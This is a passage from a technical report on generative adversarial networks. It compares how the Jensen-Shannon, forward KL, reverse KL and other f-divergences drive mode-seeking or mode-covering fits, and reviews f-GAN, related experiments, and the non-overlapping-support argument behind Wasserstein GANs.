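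Huszár used the same software to study the range between the two KL divergences. He gave the data a weight $\pi$ in the mixture, where the ordinary JSD uses one half:

$$\mathrm{JSD}_\pi = \pi\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m_\pi) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m_\pi), \qquad m_\pi = \pi\,p_{\text{data}} + (1-\pi)\,p_g.$$

This weighted JSD shrinks to zero as $\pi$ approaches 0 or 1, but its ratio to the smaller weight does not. The ratio $\mathrm{JSD}_\pi/\pi$ approaches forward KL as $\pi$ approaches 0, and $\mathrm{JSD}_\pi/(1-\pi)$ approaches reverse KL as $\pi$ approaches 1. Huszár fitted an isotropic Gaussian to two-dimensional data with $\pi$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. The fit at 0.1 behaved like maximum likelihood, and the fit at 0.99 was mode-seeking. The fit at 0.5 led him to place the ordinary JSD nearer to reverse KL.

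In adversarial training, $\pi$ is the share of real samples among those the discriminator sees, so real samples are under-represented when $\pi$ is below one half. Huszár writes that they are over-represented, which contradicts his own formula, where $\pi$ is the weight of the data. To move a GAN towards forward KL, we would have to show the discriminator more generated samples than real ones.

In *f-GAN*, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) fitted a single Gaussian to one-dimensional data with a narrow peak at $-1$ (weight 0.33, standard deviation 0.25) and a wide one at $2$ (weight 0.67, standard deviation 1.41). They computed the exact best fit for each divergence by numerical integration. The last column below, which is not from the paper, shows how much of each fitted Gaussian's probability falls on the narrow peak.

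| | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability between −1.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.01 | 1.83 | 34% |
| Best fit, forward KL | 1.01 | 1.83 | 12% |
| Best fit, JSD | 1.31 | 1.75 | 10% |
| Best fit, reverse KL | 1.58 | 1.63 | 7% |
| Wide peak alone | 2.00 | 1.41 | 3% |

The forward-KL fit has the same mean and variance as the data, as it always does when the model is a Gaussian. The mean of the JSD fit is about halfway between those of the two KL fits, and its standard deviation is also between theirs, somewhat closer to that of forward KL. All three fits, including the reverse-KL one, cover the narrow peak at least partly, because the peaks are close together compared with the width of the wide one.

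Nowozin and colleagues also trained the same Gaussian adversarially, with a small network as the discriminator. The learned means were 1.03 for forward KL, 1.29 for the JSD and 1.56 for reverse KL, all close to the exact values. They also scored each trained Gaussian on the other divergences. The one trained with the JSD was 2% worse than the best on forward KL and 14% worse than the best on reverse KL. On these data, the JSD was closer to forward KL, contrary to Huszár's judgement.

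We should expect such small differences when the model is close to the data. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* shows that all f-divergences agree, up to a constant factor, on distributions that are close together. The JSD is then about a quarter of either KL divergence. The earlier coin that lands heads three times in four roughly fits this rule. The choice of divergence has a large effect on the fit only if even the best available model is far from the data.

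Poole and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to a one-dimensional mixture of two. Minimizing forward KL or the JSD gave a wide Gaussian that covered both modes, while minimizing reverse KL or their formula for the non-saturating loss gave a narrower one that covered only the higher mode. In the experiment by Theis and colleagues, by contrast, minimizing the JSD gave a fit that covered only one mode.

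### The same fit at two distances

A simple example produces both results. The data are an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at $-3$ and $+3$ in the first case and at $-5$ and $+5$ in the second. One candidate copies the right-hand peak exactly and drops the other peak. The second candidate is a broad Gaussian centred at zero with the same variance as the data, which makes it the best Gaussian fit under forward KL. The softened reverse KL, $2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$, represents the non-saturating loss. The scores were computed for this report by numerical integration and do not come from any of the papers.

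| Peaks | Candidate | Forward KL | JSD | Reverse KL | Softened reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and +3 | One peak | 8.31 | 0.214 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| −3 and +3 | Broad, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.128 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| −5 and +5 | One peak | 24.31 | 0.216 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| −5 and +5 | Broad, variance 26 | 0.94 | 0.255 | 3.71 | 3.20 |

With the peaks at $\pm 3$, forward KL and the JSD are lower for the broad Gaussian, while reverse KL and the softened reverse KL are lower for the one-peak fit. Poole and colleagues found the same pattern. With the peaks at $\pm 5$, the JSD is also lower for the one-peak fit, and only forward KL is lower for the broad Gaussian. This matches the result of Theis and colleagues.

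The JSD of the one-peak fit barely changes between the two cases, but the JSD of the broad fit doubles because much more of its mass now falls in the gap between the peaks. The gap has the same effect as the edge of the thick coin in the background section, because both are outcomes that the model produces and the data don't. The two fits have equal JSD when the peaks are at about $\pm 4.2$, more than eight standard deviations apart.

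The choice of broad Gaussian has little effect on the comparison. Among Gaussians centred at zero, the one with the lowest JSD from the data has almost the same variance as the data, and using it would change the scores by less than 0.001.

Huszár's view that the JSD resembles reverse KL therefore holds with the peaks at $\pm 5$ but not at $\pm 3$. Reverse KL also keeps both modes when they are close enough. With the peaks at $\pm 2$, it is 0.25 for a broad Gaussian of variance 5 and 0.63 for the one-peak fit. So both divergences are mode-seeking only when the modes are far enough apart, and reverse KL becomes mode-seeking at a shorter distance than the JSD.

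The isotropic model probably also made it easier for Theis and colleagues to get a one-mode fit. An isotropic Gaussian wide enough to reach two peaks is equally wide at right angles to the line between them, where there may be no data. More of its mass then falls away from the data than in one dimension, which makes the broad fit worse.

At $\pm 5$, the broad Gaussian no longer has the lowest JSD, but it is still close to a local minimum, because small changes to its mean or variance do not lead steadily down to the one-peak fit. A gradient search that started there would stay nearby and keep both modes. Theis and colleagues started from the forward-KL solution and their search left it, so the JSD for their data can't have had such a minimum there. In general, though, we need to know where a search started before we treat its result as the global minimum of the JSD.

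### What a dropped mode costs

Suppose the data contain a mode of weight $\varepsilon$ that overlaps with nothing else, and the generator drops it but reproduces everything else in the right proportions. Within the dropped mode, $p_g$ is zero and the mixture $m$ is half of $p_{\text{data}}$, so the log ratio in the data's half of the JSD is $\log 2$. The dropped mode therefore contributes $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\log 2$ to the JSD.

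Everywhere else, the generator's density is slightly too high, by a factor of $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. The data's half of the JSD falls a little because of this and the generator's half rises by almost the same amount, which leaves only a term of order $\varepsilon^2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\log 2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

This formula does not include the distance to the dropped mode, so once the generator has no samples there, moving the mode further away does not change the divergence.

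Forward KL, by contrast, averages $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_g)$ over the data. If the fit is a Gaussian of variance 1 and the dropped mode is a similar Gaussian $\Delta$ away, the log ratio is about $\Delta^2/2$ for each data point in that mode. The mode therefore adds roughly $\varepsilon\Delta^2/2$ to the divergence, which grows without limit as $\Delta$ increases. The table gives the exact divergences for modes 10 standard deviations apart, where the overlap is negligible.

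| Weight of the dropped mode | JSD | Reverse KL | Softened reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.693 | 0.262 | 24.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.357 | 0.122 | 14.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.105 | 0.033 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0035 | 0.0101 | 0.0031 | 0.44 |

At 20 standard deviations, the forward KL for a dropped mode of weight 0.01 would be 1.94, and the other three numbers in that row would stay the same. For comparison with the JSD column, a generator that never drew one of the ten digits but drew the other nine perfectly would have a JSD of about 0.036, which is 5% of the maximum.

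Minimizing the JSD drops a mode only if covering it would give a higher JSD. The bound on the JSD from dropping a mode doesn't guarantee this, but for a model with one peak it happens when the data's peaks are far enough apart. Suppose the model's density is at least $h$ at both of the data's peaks. Since the density has only one peak, it must also be at least $h$ everywhere between them. The total probability is 1, so $h$ can't be greater than 1 divided by the distance between the peaks. As that distance grows, a model that treats both peaks alike therefore puts less and less of its mass near either of them, and its JSD rises towards $\log 2$, or 0.693. A model that matches one of two equal peaks and drops the other has a JSD of at most 0.216, so at some distance its JSD becomes the lower of the two.

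The forward KL of the broad fit also grows with distance, but much more slowly than that of the one-peak fit. With peaks at $\pm d$ and negligible overlap, it is $\tfrac12\log(1+d^2) - \log 2$ for the broad fit and $d^2 - \log 2$ for the one-peak fit. At $d = 100$ these are 3.9 and about 10,000. The one-peak fit never has the lower forward KL, whatever the distance.

The same calculation shows the effect of Huszár's weight $\pi$. For a small dropped mode, $\mathrm{JSD}_\pi/\pi$ is about $\varepsilon\log(1/\pi)$, which is $0.69\varepsilon$ at $\pi = 0.5$, $2.3\varepsilon$ at $\pi = 0.1$ and $4.6\varepsilon$ at $\pi = 0.01$. Lowering $\pi$ raises the penalty for dropping a mode, but it remains bounded for any fixed $\pi$ above zero. A one-peaked model will therefore still drop a mode if the modes are far enough apart, although the distance needed increases as $\pi$ falls.

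### Why the larger mode wins

Fitting either of two equal peaks gives the same JSD. If the peaks are unequal, fitting the larger gives a lower JSD, because the JSD increases with the weight of the dropped mode. For example, if two peaks far apart have weights 0.7 and 0.3, fitting the larger gives a JSD of 0.117 and fitting the smaller gives 0.342. The order is the same for reverse KL, at 0.36 and 1.20, and for the softened reverse KL, at 0.12 and 0.52.

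Unequal weights also reduce the distance between modes at which the JSD favors dropping one. With peaks at $-3$ and $+3$, the best fit under the JSD covered both modes when their weights were equal. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a Gaussian that copies the larger peak and drops the smaller has a JSD of 0.036, compared with 0.103 for the Gaussian with the data's mean and variance.

The complaint that the original GAN "can fit only the principal mode" is correct only if the model has a single peak and the data's modes are well separated, clearly unequal, or some combination of the two. This assumes the minimax loss and an optimal discriminator. The non-saturating loss drops a mode more readily, as the equal peaks at $\pm 3$ show.

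### Li and Farnia's conditions

Li and Farnia (2023), in *Mode-Seeking Divergences*, gave a general account of which f-divergences behave this way. With $t$ for the ratio $p_{\text{data}}/p_g$, they call an f-divergence "strongly mode-seeking" if its function $f(t)$ meets two conditions:

- **Condition I:** $f(t)/t$ has a finite limit as $t$ goes to infinity.
- **Condition II:** $f$ is strongly convex on the interval from 0 to some $s$ greater than 1. In other words, its curvature stays above a fixed positive number there.

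Condition I requires the penalty for a dropped mode to be bounded. Where the generator has almost no density, $t$ is huge and each unit of data probability contributes about $f(t)/t$. The JSD meets this condition because $f(t) = t\log\frac{2t}{t+1} + \log\frac{2}{t+1}$, so $f(t)/t$ tends to $\log 2$ as $t$ grows. (This $f$ gives twice the JSD as defined here, which is consistent with the penalty of $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\log 2$.) Reverse KL, with $f(t) = -\log t$, also meets it. Forward KL fails it because $f(t) = t\log t$, so $f(t)/t = \log t$ grows without bound.

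Total variation illustrates what Condition II adds, because it does not satisfy that condition. It measures how much probability two distributions fail to share, and its generator is $f(t) = \tfrac12|t-1|$. Its penalty for a dropped mode is bounded, but $f$ has no curvature because it consists of two straight lines. Suppose the data has two equal Gaussian peaks far apart, each with standard deviation 1, and the model is a Gaussian centred on one of them. The total variation is one half for every model standard deviation between 1 and 2, because each of these Gaussians covers the half unit of probability in that peak. Minimising total variation therefore drops the other mode but does not determine the width of the fit on the mode it keeps. Strong convexity removes this freedom by penalising any departure from the right proportions.

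Their theorem concerns densities that are symmetric and quasiconcave, meaning they have one peak and fall away from it on all sides. As *On Convergence in Wasserstein Distance and f-divergence Minimization Problems* restates it, if we fit such a density to a mixture of such densities by minimising a strongly mode-seeking divergence, the best fit coincides with one of the modes. The theorem covers both the JSD and reverse KL. The softened reverse KL also meets the two conditions, since for its $f(t) = (t+1)\log\frac{t+1}{2t}$, $f(t)/t$ has a finite limit and the second derivative, $1/(t^2(t+1))$, is positive and decreasing.

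The restatement omits a condition that the result needs, which is a minimum distance between the modes. The JSD is strongly mode-seeking, but with equal Gaussian peaks at $\pm 3$, six standard deviations apart, it is lower for the broad Gaussian than for a copy of either peak. At ten standard deviations, the copy has the lower JSD. The label "strongly mode-seeking" is therefore not enough to predict the fit without checking the distance. The distance required depends on the divergence and on the shapes and weights of the peaks.

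This also explains why researchers classify the JSD in different ways. Li and Farnia's conditions put it in the same class as reverse KL. The tail weights in the previous section make it neither mode-seeking nor mode-covering. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (Xu, Nie and Vahdat, 2025) rates several divergences for compressing a slow image generator into a fast one. It lists reverse KL and the softened reverse KL as mode-seeking, forward KL as not mode-seeking, and the JSD as "medium".

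Li and Farnia's conditions apply when the modes are very far apart, where the JSD and reverse KL give the same kind of fit. "Medium" describes the JSD better at moderate distances. Reverse KL penalises samples in the gap without limit, while the JSD penalises them by at most $\tfrac12\log 2$ per unit of probability. As the modes move apart, the JSD's best fit therefore covers both of them up to a larger distance than reverse KL's does.

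*Uni-Instruct* (2025), which also concerns fast image generators, goes further and takes a smaller limit in Condition I to mean a stronger tendency to seek modes. The limit can't rank divergences this way because its size depends on how we write $f$, and only whether it is finite depends on the divergence itself. Adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $f$ shifts the limit without changing the divergence, because the average of $t$ over the generator's samples is 1. For example, reverse KL has a limit of 0 when written as $-\log t$, but a limit of 1, higher than the JSD's $\log 2$, when written as $-\log t + t - 1$.

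Many other divergences meet both conditions, so replacing the JSD with another f-divergence does not necessarily help. For example, the squared Hellinger distance, with $f(t) = (\sqrt{t}-1)^2$, has a limit of 1 and a curvature that decreases with $t$ but stays positive. A one-peaked model that minimises it will therefore also drop modes that are far enough apart. The Wasserstein distance, which is not an f-divergence, can fail differently, by leaving a one-peaked model on no mode.

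One-mode fits also occur outside adversarial training. Mean-field variational inference approximates a complicated distribution by one whose variables are all independent, by minimising reverse KL. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (2025) starts from the common observation that, when the target is a mixture of two components, the approximation tends to put most of its mass near one of them. It proves explicit bounds on the share that each component receives when the two are sufficiently separated. The method uses neither a discriminator nor the JSD, but like the Gaussian fits, it combines a restricted model with a divergence that increases by only a limited amount when the model misses a mode.

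All these results depend on restricting the model to one Gaussian. A generator that can produce several peaks may still lose some of them, but the argument about covering the gap does not explain why.

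## Training with any f-divergence

To see how the choice of divergence affects a network that can produce many peaks, we need to train the same GAN with several divergences and compare the results. Nowozin and colleagues made this possible with f-GAN, which extends adversarial training from the JSD to every f-divergence. They built on Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan's method for estimating divergences from samples.

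### A lower bound from straight lines

An f-divergence is the average of $f(u)$ over the generator's samples, where $u = p_{\text{data}}/p_g$. We can't compute it directly because we know neither density. The method replaces the curve $f$ with straight lines, whose averages we can estimate from samples alone.

A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent lines. Among all lines with slope $t$, the highest one that stays below $f$ is $ut - f^*(t)$, where

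$$f^*(t) = \sup_{u>0}\,\{\,ut - f(u)\,\}$$

is the convex conjugate of $f$. It follows that $f(u) \ge ut - f^*(t)$ for every slope $t$, and the two sides are equal when $t = f'(u)$. For forward KL, $f(u) = u\log u$, so the derivative of $ut - u\log u$ is $t - \log u - 1$. This is zero at $u = e^{t-1}$, and substituting that value gives $f^*(t) = e^{t-1}$.

We can choose a different slope at each data point. Call it $T(x)$ and average the inequality over the generator's samples:

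$$D_f \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_g}\big[u(x)\,T(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p_g}\big[f^*(T(x))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\big[T(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p_g}\big[f^*(T(x))\big].$$

The equality holds because multiplying $p_g$ by $u$ gives $p_{\text{data}}$. The right-hand side contains one average over real data and one over generated samples, so we can estimate it without knowing the densities.

In f-GAN, a neural network computes $T$ and takes the place of the discriminator. Training adjusts $T$ to raise the bound and the generator to lower it. The bound equals the divergence when

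$$T^*(x) = f'\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}\right).$$

If the data are again tosses of a fair coin and the generator lands heads three times in four, the ratio $u$ is 2/3 for heads and 2 for tails. For forward KL, $T^* = 1 + \log u$, which is 0.595 for heads and 1.693 for tails. The average of $T^*$ over the data is 1.144, and the average of $e^{T^*-1} = u$ over the generator's tosses is 1. The difference, 0.144, is the forward KL. A network that returned 1 for both heads and tails would give a bound of zero.

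### The original GAN as a special case

To recover the original value function, choose

$$f(u) = u\log u - (u+1)\log(u+1).$$

The derivative of $ut - f(u)$ is $t - \log\frac{u}{u+1}$, which is zero when $e^t = \frac{u}{u+1}$. At that point $ut - f(u)$ simplifies to $\log(u+1)$. Since $u + 1 = 1/(1-e^t)$, the conjugate is

$$f^*(t) = -\log(1 - e^t).$$

Now write $T(x) = \log D(x)$. Then $f^*(T(x)) = -\log(1 - D(x))$, and the bound becomes

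$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[\log(1 - D(x))],$$

which is the 2014 value function. The best $T$ is $f'(u) = \log\frac{u}{u+1}$, the logarithm of the optimal discriminator. For a perfect fit, $f(1) = -\log 4$, the minimum that Goodfellow and colleagues found.

Some conjugates are defined only for certain values of $t$. For example, the one above requires $t < 0$. Nowozin and colleagues therefore use an output activation to map the network's unrestricted output $v$ into the allowed range.

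| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Conjugate $f^*(t)$ | Best $T$ | Output activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u\log u$ | $e^{t-1}$ | $1+\log u$ | $v$ |
| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | $-1-\log(-t)$ | $-1/u$ | $-e^{-v}$ |
| JSD (doubled) | $u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$ | $-\log(2-e^t)$ | $\log\frac{2u}{u+1}$ | $\log 2-\log(1+e^{-v})$ |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $(u-1)^2$ | $\frac14t^2+t$ | $2(u-1)$ | $v$ |
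| Original GAN | $u\log u-(u+1)\log(u+1)$ | $-\log(1-e^t)$ | $\log\frac{u}{u+1}$ | $-\log(1+e^{-v})$ |

Pearson $\chi^2$ is the integral of $(p_{\text{data}}-p_g)^2/p_g$, so it penalises neglecting data even more heavily than forward KL does. The f-GAN paper prints $p_{\text{data}}$ in the denominator, which does not match its own $f$. The rows for the JSD and the original GAN describe the same training, because the two objectives differ only by the constant $\log 4$ for the same network output $v$.

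Nowozin and colleagues also simplified the algorithm by updating both networks after a single backward pass. They proved that this version converges near a saddle point if the objective there is strongly convex in the generator's weights and strongly concave in the discriminator's. A perfect fit does not meet this condition, because the best $T$ is then constant and the objective is flat in the generator's weights.

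### How the generator's update changes the divergence

The f-GAN paper offers two updates for the generator. The first lowers the bound by raising the average of $f^*(T)$ over generated samples. The second raises the average of $T$ itself, which generalises the non-saturating loss. Nowozin and colleagues found the second update useful for other divergences too, and argued that it has the same stationary point.

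When $T$ is optimal, both updates move each generated sample in the direction in which $\log u$ rises fastest, as the two original GAN losses do. *A Unified Framework for Data-Free One-Step Sampling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) derives this for a broad class of f-divergences. The divergences differ only in how strongly they push a sample with a given $u$. Since $f^*(f'(u)) = uf'(u) - f(u)$, the first update has strength $u^2f''(u)$. The alternative follows the gradient of $f'(u)$, so its strength is $uf''(u)$, which is the first update's strength divided by $u$.

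That division reduces the push on samples in regions that the generator neglects, where $u$ is large, and increases it on samples that look unlike the data. It also turns one divergence into another:

| Divergence named in the loss | Strength when lowering the bound | Strength under the alternative | Divergence that the alternative minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $2u^2$ | $2u$ | Forward KL |
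| Forward KL | $u$ | $1$ | Reverse KL |
| JSD | $u/(1+u)$ | $1/(1+u)$ | Softened reverse KL |
| Reverse KL | $1$ | $1/u$ | Neyman $\chi^2$ |

Neyman $\chi^2$ divides by $p_{\text{data}}$ where Pearson $\chi^2$ divides by $p_g$, so it is more strongly mode-seeking than reverse KL. Shannon and colleagues derived the results for forward KL, the JSD and reverse KL, and the Pearson result follows from the same rule. They also showed that the argument for a common stationary point fails unless the generator can match the data.

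The coin example confirms the result for forward KL. When the probability of heads is 3/4, forward KL rises with that probability at a rate of 1.333. The update that lowers the bound has the same slope. The alternative update has a slope of 1.099, which is the slope of reverse KL.

A GAN described as trained with forward KL may therefore have minimised reverse KL. Fedus and colleagues list f-GAN among the papers that use the non-saturating loss by default, and the f-GAN paper's description of its image experiments does not specify which update they used.

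### f-GAN on digits and classrooms

Nowozin and colleagues trained the same pair of small networks on MNIST with eight different objectives, for one hour each. They scored each generator by kernel density estimation, where a higher score is better. They drew about 16,000 images from the generator, placed a small Gaussian around each, and measured the average log-likelihood that the resulting density gave to 10,000 test images. For comparison, they scored a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model trained on an approximation to maximum likelihood, and applied the same estimator to the training images.

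| Trained with | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | 429 |
| Forward KL | 416 |
| JSD | 367 |
| Reverse KL | 319 |
| Original GAN | 305 |
| Neyman $\chi^2$ | 300 |
| Squared Hellinger | −708 |
| Jeffrey (forward plus reverse KL) | −2101 |
| VAE | 445 |
| Training images | 502 |

The divergences that penalise neglected data most heavily are at the top of the table. We would expect this order under either generator update if the divergence affected coverage. Nowozin and colleagues found it reassuring that forward KL scored well above the original GAN.

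However, the differences are small compared with the noise. Repeated runs differed by up to 50 nats, and the paper calls the results "not entirely conclusive". The JSD and the original GAN objective are equivalent, yet their scores differ by 62 nats, more than the 49 between forward KL and the JSD. Failed training is a more likely cause of the two very low scores than how the divergences treat missing modes, since Jeffrey penalises neglected data as heavily as forward KL does.

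The score is also a poor measure of missing modes. A generator can lose likelihood by omitting a digit or by drawing all ten slightly wrong, and the average does not distinguish the two. Nowozin and colleagues acknowledged that estimating the likelihood accurately for 784-pixel images would need infeasibly many samples.

Their larger experiment used 168,103 photographs of classrooms from the LSUN image collection, reduced to 96 by 96 pixels. They kept DCGAN's architecture and training settings and changed only the objective. The original GAN objective, forward KL and squared Hellinger each gave "equally realistic samples". Squared Hellinger's poor score of −708 on MNIST was therefore probably specific to that set-up.

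A generator can produce realistic images and still miss modes, and the paper shows only 16 samples per divergence. If one kind of classroom made up 5% of a generator's output, 16 random samples would contain none of it 44% of the time. The experiment gives no sign that the choice of divergence affects how the images look, and it provides almost no information about missing modes.

Nowozin and colleagues explained the similarity by saying that the learned distributions differ only when the generator is not rich enough to match the data. This is correct at the global minimum with an unrestricted discriminator, where every f-divergence selects the data distribution. It does not cover training that stops elsewhere, because the strengths in the earlier table affect the generator's path during training even when a perfect fit exists.

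### Changing only the generator's loss on CIFAR-10

Poole and colleagues better isolated the effect of the generator's loss. They trained every discriminator with the original GAN objective and converted its output into an estimate of the density ratio, $\hat u = D/(1-D)$. They could then train the generator to minimise the average of $f(\hat u)$ over its samples, for any choice of $f$. They kept the architecture and training settings the same throughout.

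They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Most of the generator losses came from the $\alpha$-divergences, a family that runs from strongly mode-seeking at low $\alpha$ to mode-covering at high $\alpha$. The strongly mode-seeking losses, $\alpha = -3$ and $\alpha = -1$, produced samples with too many greens and browns that did not capture the diversity of the classes. Squared Hellinger ($\alpha = 0.5$) and forward KL produced more varied colours and classes, and the images looked no worse.

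This is the best evidence in the early papers that the generator's loss affects diversity, since only that loss changed. But Poole and colleagues judged the samples by eye, which they called "potentially fraught", and they did not count classes.

The experiment is weaker evidence about forward KL itself because, as an earlier section explained, training on Poole and colleagues' formula leaves out the effect of $p_g$ on the ratio. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for differentiating a divergence between distributions. Under this rule, samples should move to reduce the divergence's first variation, which is the rate at which the divergence changes as we add probability at a point. Yi and colleagues showed that this rate is $f(u) - uf'(u)$ for an f-divergence, whereas Poole and colleagues used $f(u)$ alone.

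For reverse KL, Poole and colleagues' quantity differs from the correct one only by a constant, so the update is correct. For forward KL, the correct quantity is $-u$, which always favours moving samples to where the generator under-represents the data more. Their version is $u\log u$, which falls until $u = 1/e$, or $D \approx 0.27$, and then rises, so the update pushes any sample that the discriminator rates above 0.27 in the wrong direction.

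In the coin example, $u\log u$ is $-0.27$ for heads and $1.39$ for tails. The generator already produces heads too often, and this loss rewards it for producing them even more often. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the loss would have pushed the generator in the right direction on samples that the discriminator confidently recognised as generated, which may be why it worked at all. The extra diversity shows that changing the generator's loss can help, but we can't attribute that diversity to minimising forward KL.

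### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow once shared the common view that GANs produce sharp images because they minimise the JSD, while VAEs produce blurry ones because they minimise forward KL. By the end of 2016 he had rejected this explanation, and the matching one for missing modes, for two reasons.

"NIPS 2016 Tutorial: Generative Adversarial Networks" reported that GANs trained with forward KL still produced sharp samples and still selected few modes, and illustrated this with f-GAN samples. If GANs still miss modes when trained with a mode-covering divergence, the JSD is unlikely to be the main cause.

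The other was that GANs often produce fewer modes than their capacity allows. Even reverse KL favours as many modes as the model can represent. With ten equally common digits, reverse KL is 2.30 for a generator that draws one digit perfectly and no others, and 0.105 for one that draws nine. The JSDs are 0.526 and 0.036. Under both divergences, a generator that can draw nine digits therefore does better by drawing all nine than by drawing one, provided that it can add digits without also producing meaningless images between them.

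Goodfellow concluded that the training procedure was at fault. His second argument is stronger because it does not depend on whether anyone had successfully trained a GAN on forward KL. In a later example supporting this argument, Shannon and colleagues trained a StyleGAN-like generator on MNIST, using the original discriminator loss and a reverse-KL generator loss, and it produced only various forms of the digit 1. Such a network should be able to draw other digits, so reverse KL's preference between imperfect fits does not explain a collapse this severe.

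### Did the forward-KL GANs minimise forward KL?

Goodfellow's first argument has a gap, because a GAN trained with a forward KL loss may not minimise forward KL. One reason is the generator's update. If the f-GAN samples came from the non-saturating version, the generators followed the gradient of reverse KL, and it would be unsurprising that they found few modes.

His tutorial also describes a generator loss, derived in his 2014 paper, that does target forward KL. The generator maximises the average of $D/(1-D)$, the estimated ratio $\hat u$, which is the same as lowering the f-GAN bound for forward KL. Poole and colleagues noted that he had not tested this loss in the 2014 paper.

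Even with this loss and a perfect discriminator, the generator may never get a gradient from the penalty for a missing mode. Maximum likelihood averages over real examples, including those in the missing mode, but a GAN's generator gets its gradient only at its own samples, and none of those are in a mode it has dropped.

This effect is large for the equal peaks at $\pm 5$ from the previous section when the generator copies the right-hand one. The ratio is then $u(x) = \tfrac12(1 + e^{-10x})$. The exact gradient of forward KL with respect to the generator's mean is 5, which pulls the mean strongly towards the missing peak. But half of that gradient comes from samples below $-5$, which the generator produces about once in $10^{23}$ draws. A typical batch of 4,096 samples gives a gradient of about $10^{-9}$. The generator would stay where it is, although a broad Gaussian has a much lower forward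 KL.

The other f-divergences give almost no gradient here either. The ratio is close to one half at nearly every generated sample, so $\log u$ barely rises in any direction, and rescaling its gradient makes no difference. This is consistent with Shannon and colleagues' MNIST example. Their discriminator had learned that the other nine digits were badly under-represented, but the generator did not use this information. They suggested optimisation difficulties and the weak penalty for neglected data as reasons.

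Forward KL has more influence before a mode is lost. If the generator still produces a few samples near a neglected peak, those samples get a very strong push, because its strength is proportional to $u$. This may be why f-GAN's one-dimensional fits came close to the exact forward-KL solution, since the peaks were near each other and the generator's samples reached both.

That strong push also makes training noisy because, as Goodfellow pointed out, a handful of samples then supply nearly all of the gradient in each batch. The push also depends on the ratio being accurate where it is hardest to estimate. *Minimizing f-Divergences by Interpolating Velocity Fields* (2023) shows that a small error in the estimated ratio can cause huge errors in the gradient. More recently, when compressing diffusion models, Xu and colleagues saw much larger fluctuations with forward KL than with the JSD on a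 large dataset, and suspected inaccurate ratios. *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling* (2026) gives a similar practical reason for preferring the JSD to KL, namely that its symmetry and upper limit tend to make training more stable.

Limiting the discriminator's capacity also changes the objective. In *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs*, Liu and Chaudhuri (2018) studied forward-KL GANs with a discriminator that is linear in a fixed set of features. They proved that the best generator is a combination of the maximum-likelihood solution and the one that matches the average features (the method of moments).

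As in the earlier logistic-regression example, a discriminator that is linear in $x$ itself can detect only a difference in means. With the peaks at $\pm 5$, a Gaussian of variance 1 centred midway between them has the same mean as the data, so it reaches the lowest possible value of the training objective even though it covers neither peak and its forward KL is 11.8.

Theory from 2026 supports Goodfellow's conclusion more than his first argument for it. If all f-divergences move samples in the same direction, replacing one with another cannot supply a missing direction, but a better estimate of the density ratio between the modes might. *Gradient Flow Drifting* (2026) removes the discriminator and estimates both densities by smoothing the samples with a kernel, which spreads some of each density into the space around the points. In two-dimensional toy problems, a mixture of reverse KL and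 a $\chi^2$ divergence quickly reached every mode and produced precise samples, while two mode-covering alternatives produced blurred ones. This result comes from inspecting plots of low-dimensional data, where smoothing works far better than for images, but it shows that a loss containing reverse KL need not drop modes when samples receive a usable signal.

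## Distributions that do not overlap, and the Wasserstein distance

When real and generated samples occupy separate regions, the JSD is $\log 2$ whether the generator is nearly perfect or useless. Arjovsky and Bottou argued in 2017 that this lack of overlap is normal for images. Their argument led to the Wasserstein GAN, which replaces the JSD with the Wasserstein distance, which still changes with how far apart the distributions are when they do not overlap.

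### Thin surfaces and perfect discriminators

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions, because each pixel has three colour values. A generator often starts from only about 100 random numbers. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a network with the usual activation functions maps those numbers onto a collection of surfaces with at most 100 dimensions. These surfaces fill none of the image space's volume, much as a long wire can bend in every direction without filling a room. They also cited evidence that real images lie very close to a low-dimensional surface.

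Two such surfaces rarely overlap over a whole region. Two wires in a room usually miss each other, and two sheets of paper cross along a line, which has no area. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that an arbitrarily small random shift of the surfaces removes, with probability 1, any overlap larger than such a crossing. If each distribution is spread continuously over its own surface, a sample has zero probability of falling on the crossing. A discriminator can then return 1 for real samples and 0 for generated ones without error, even if the surfaces are very close.

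The JSD is therefore $\log 2$ even if the surfaces cross, and the minimax gradient vanishes. The perfect discriminator outputs 0 at generated samples. This is its lowest possible output, so if the discriminator is differentiable, its gradient there must be zero, which gives the generator no direction in which to move its samples.

A real discriminator is never quite perfect, so Arjovsky and Bottou also proved a bound for approximate ones. If the discriminator's value and slope together differ from those of the perfect one by less than $\varepsilon$, the minimax gradient is smaller than

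$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the samples respond to a change in the generator's weights. Better discriminators therefore give weaker gradients.

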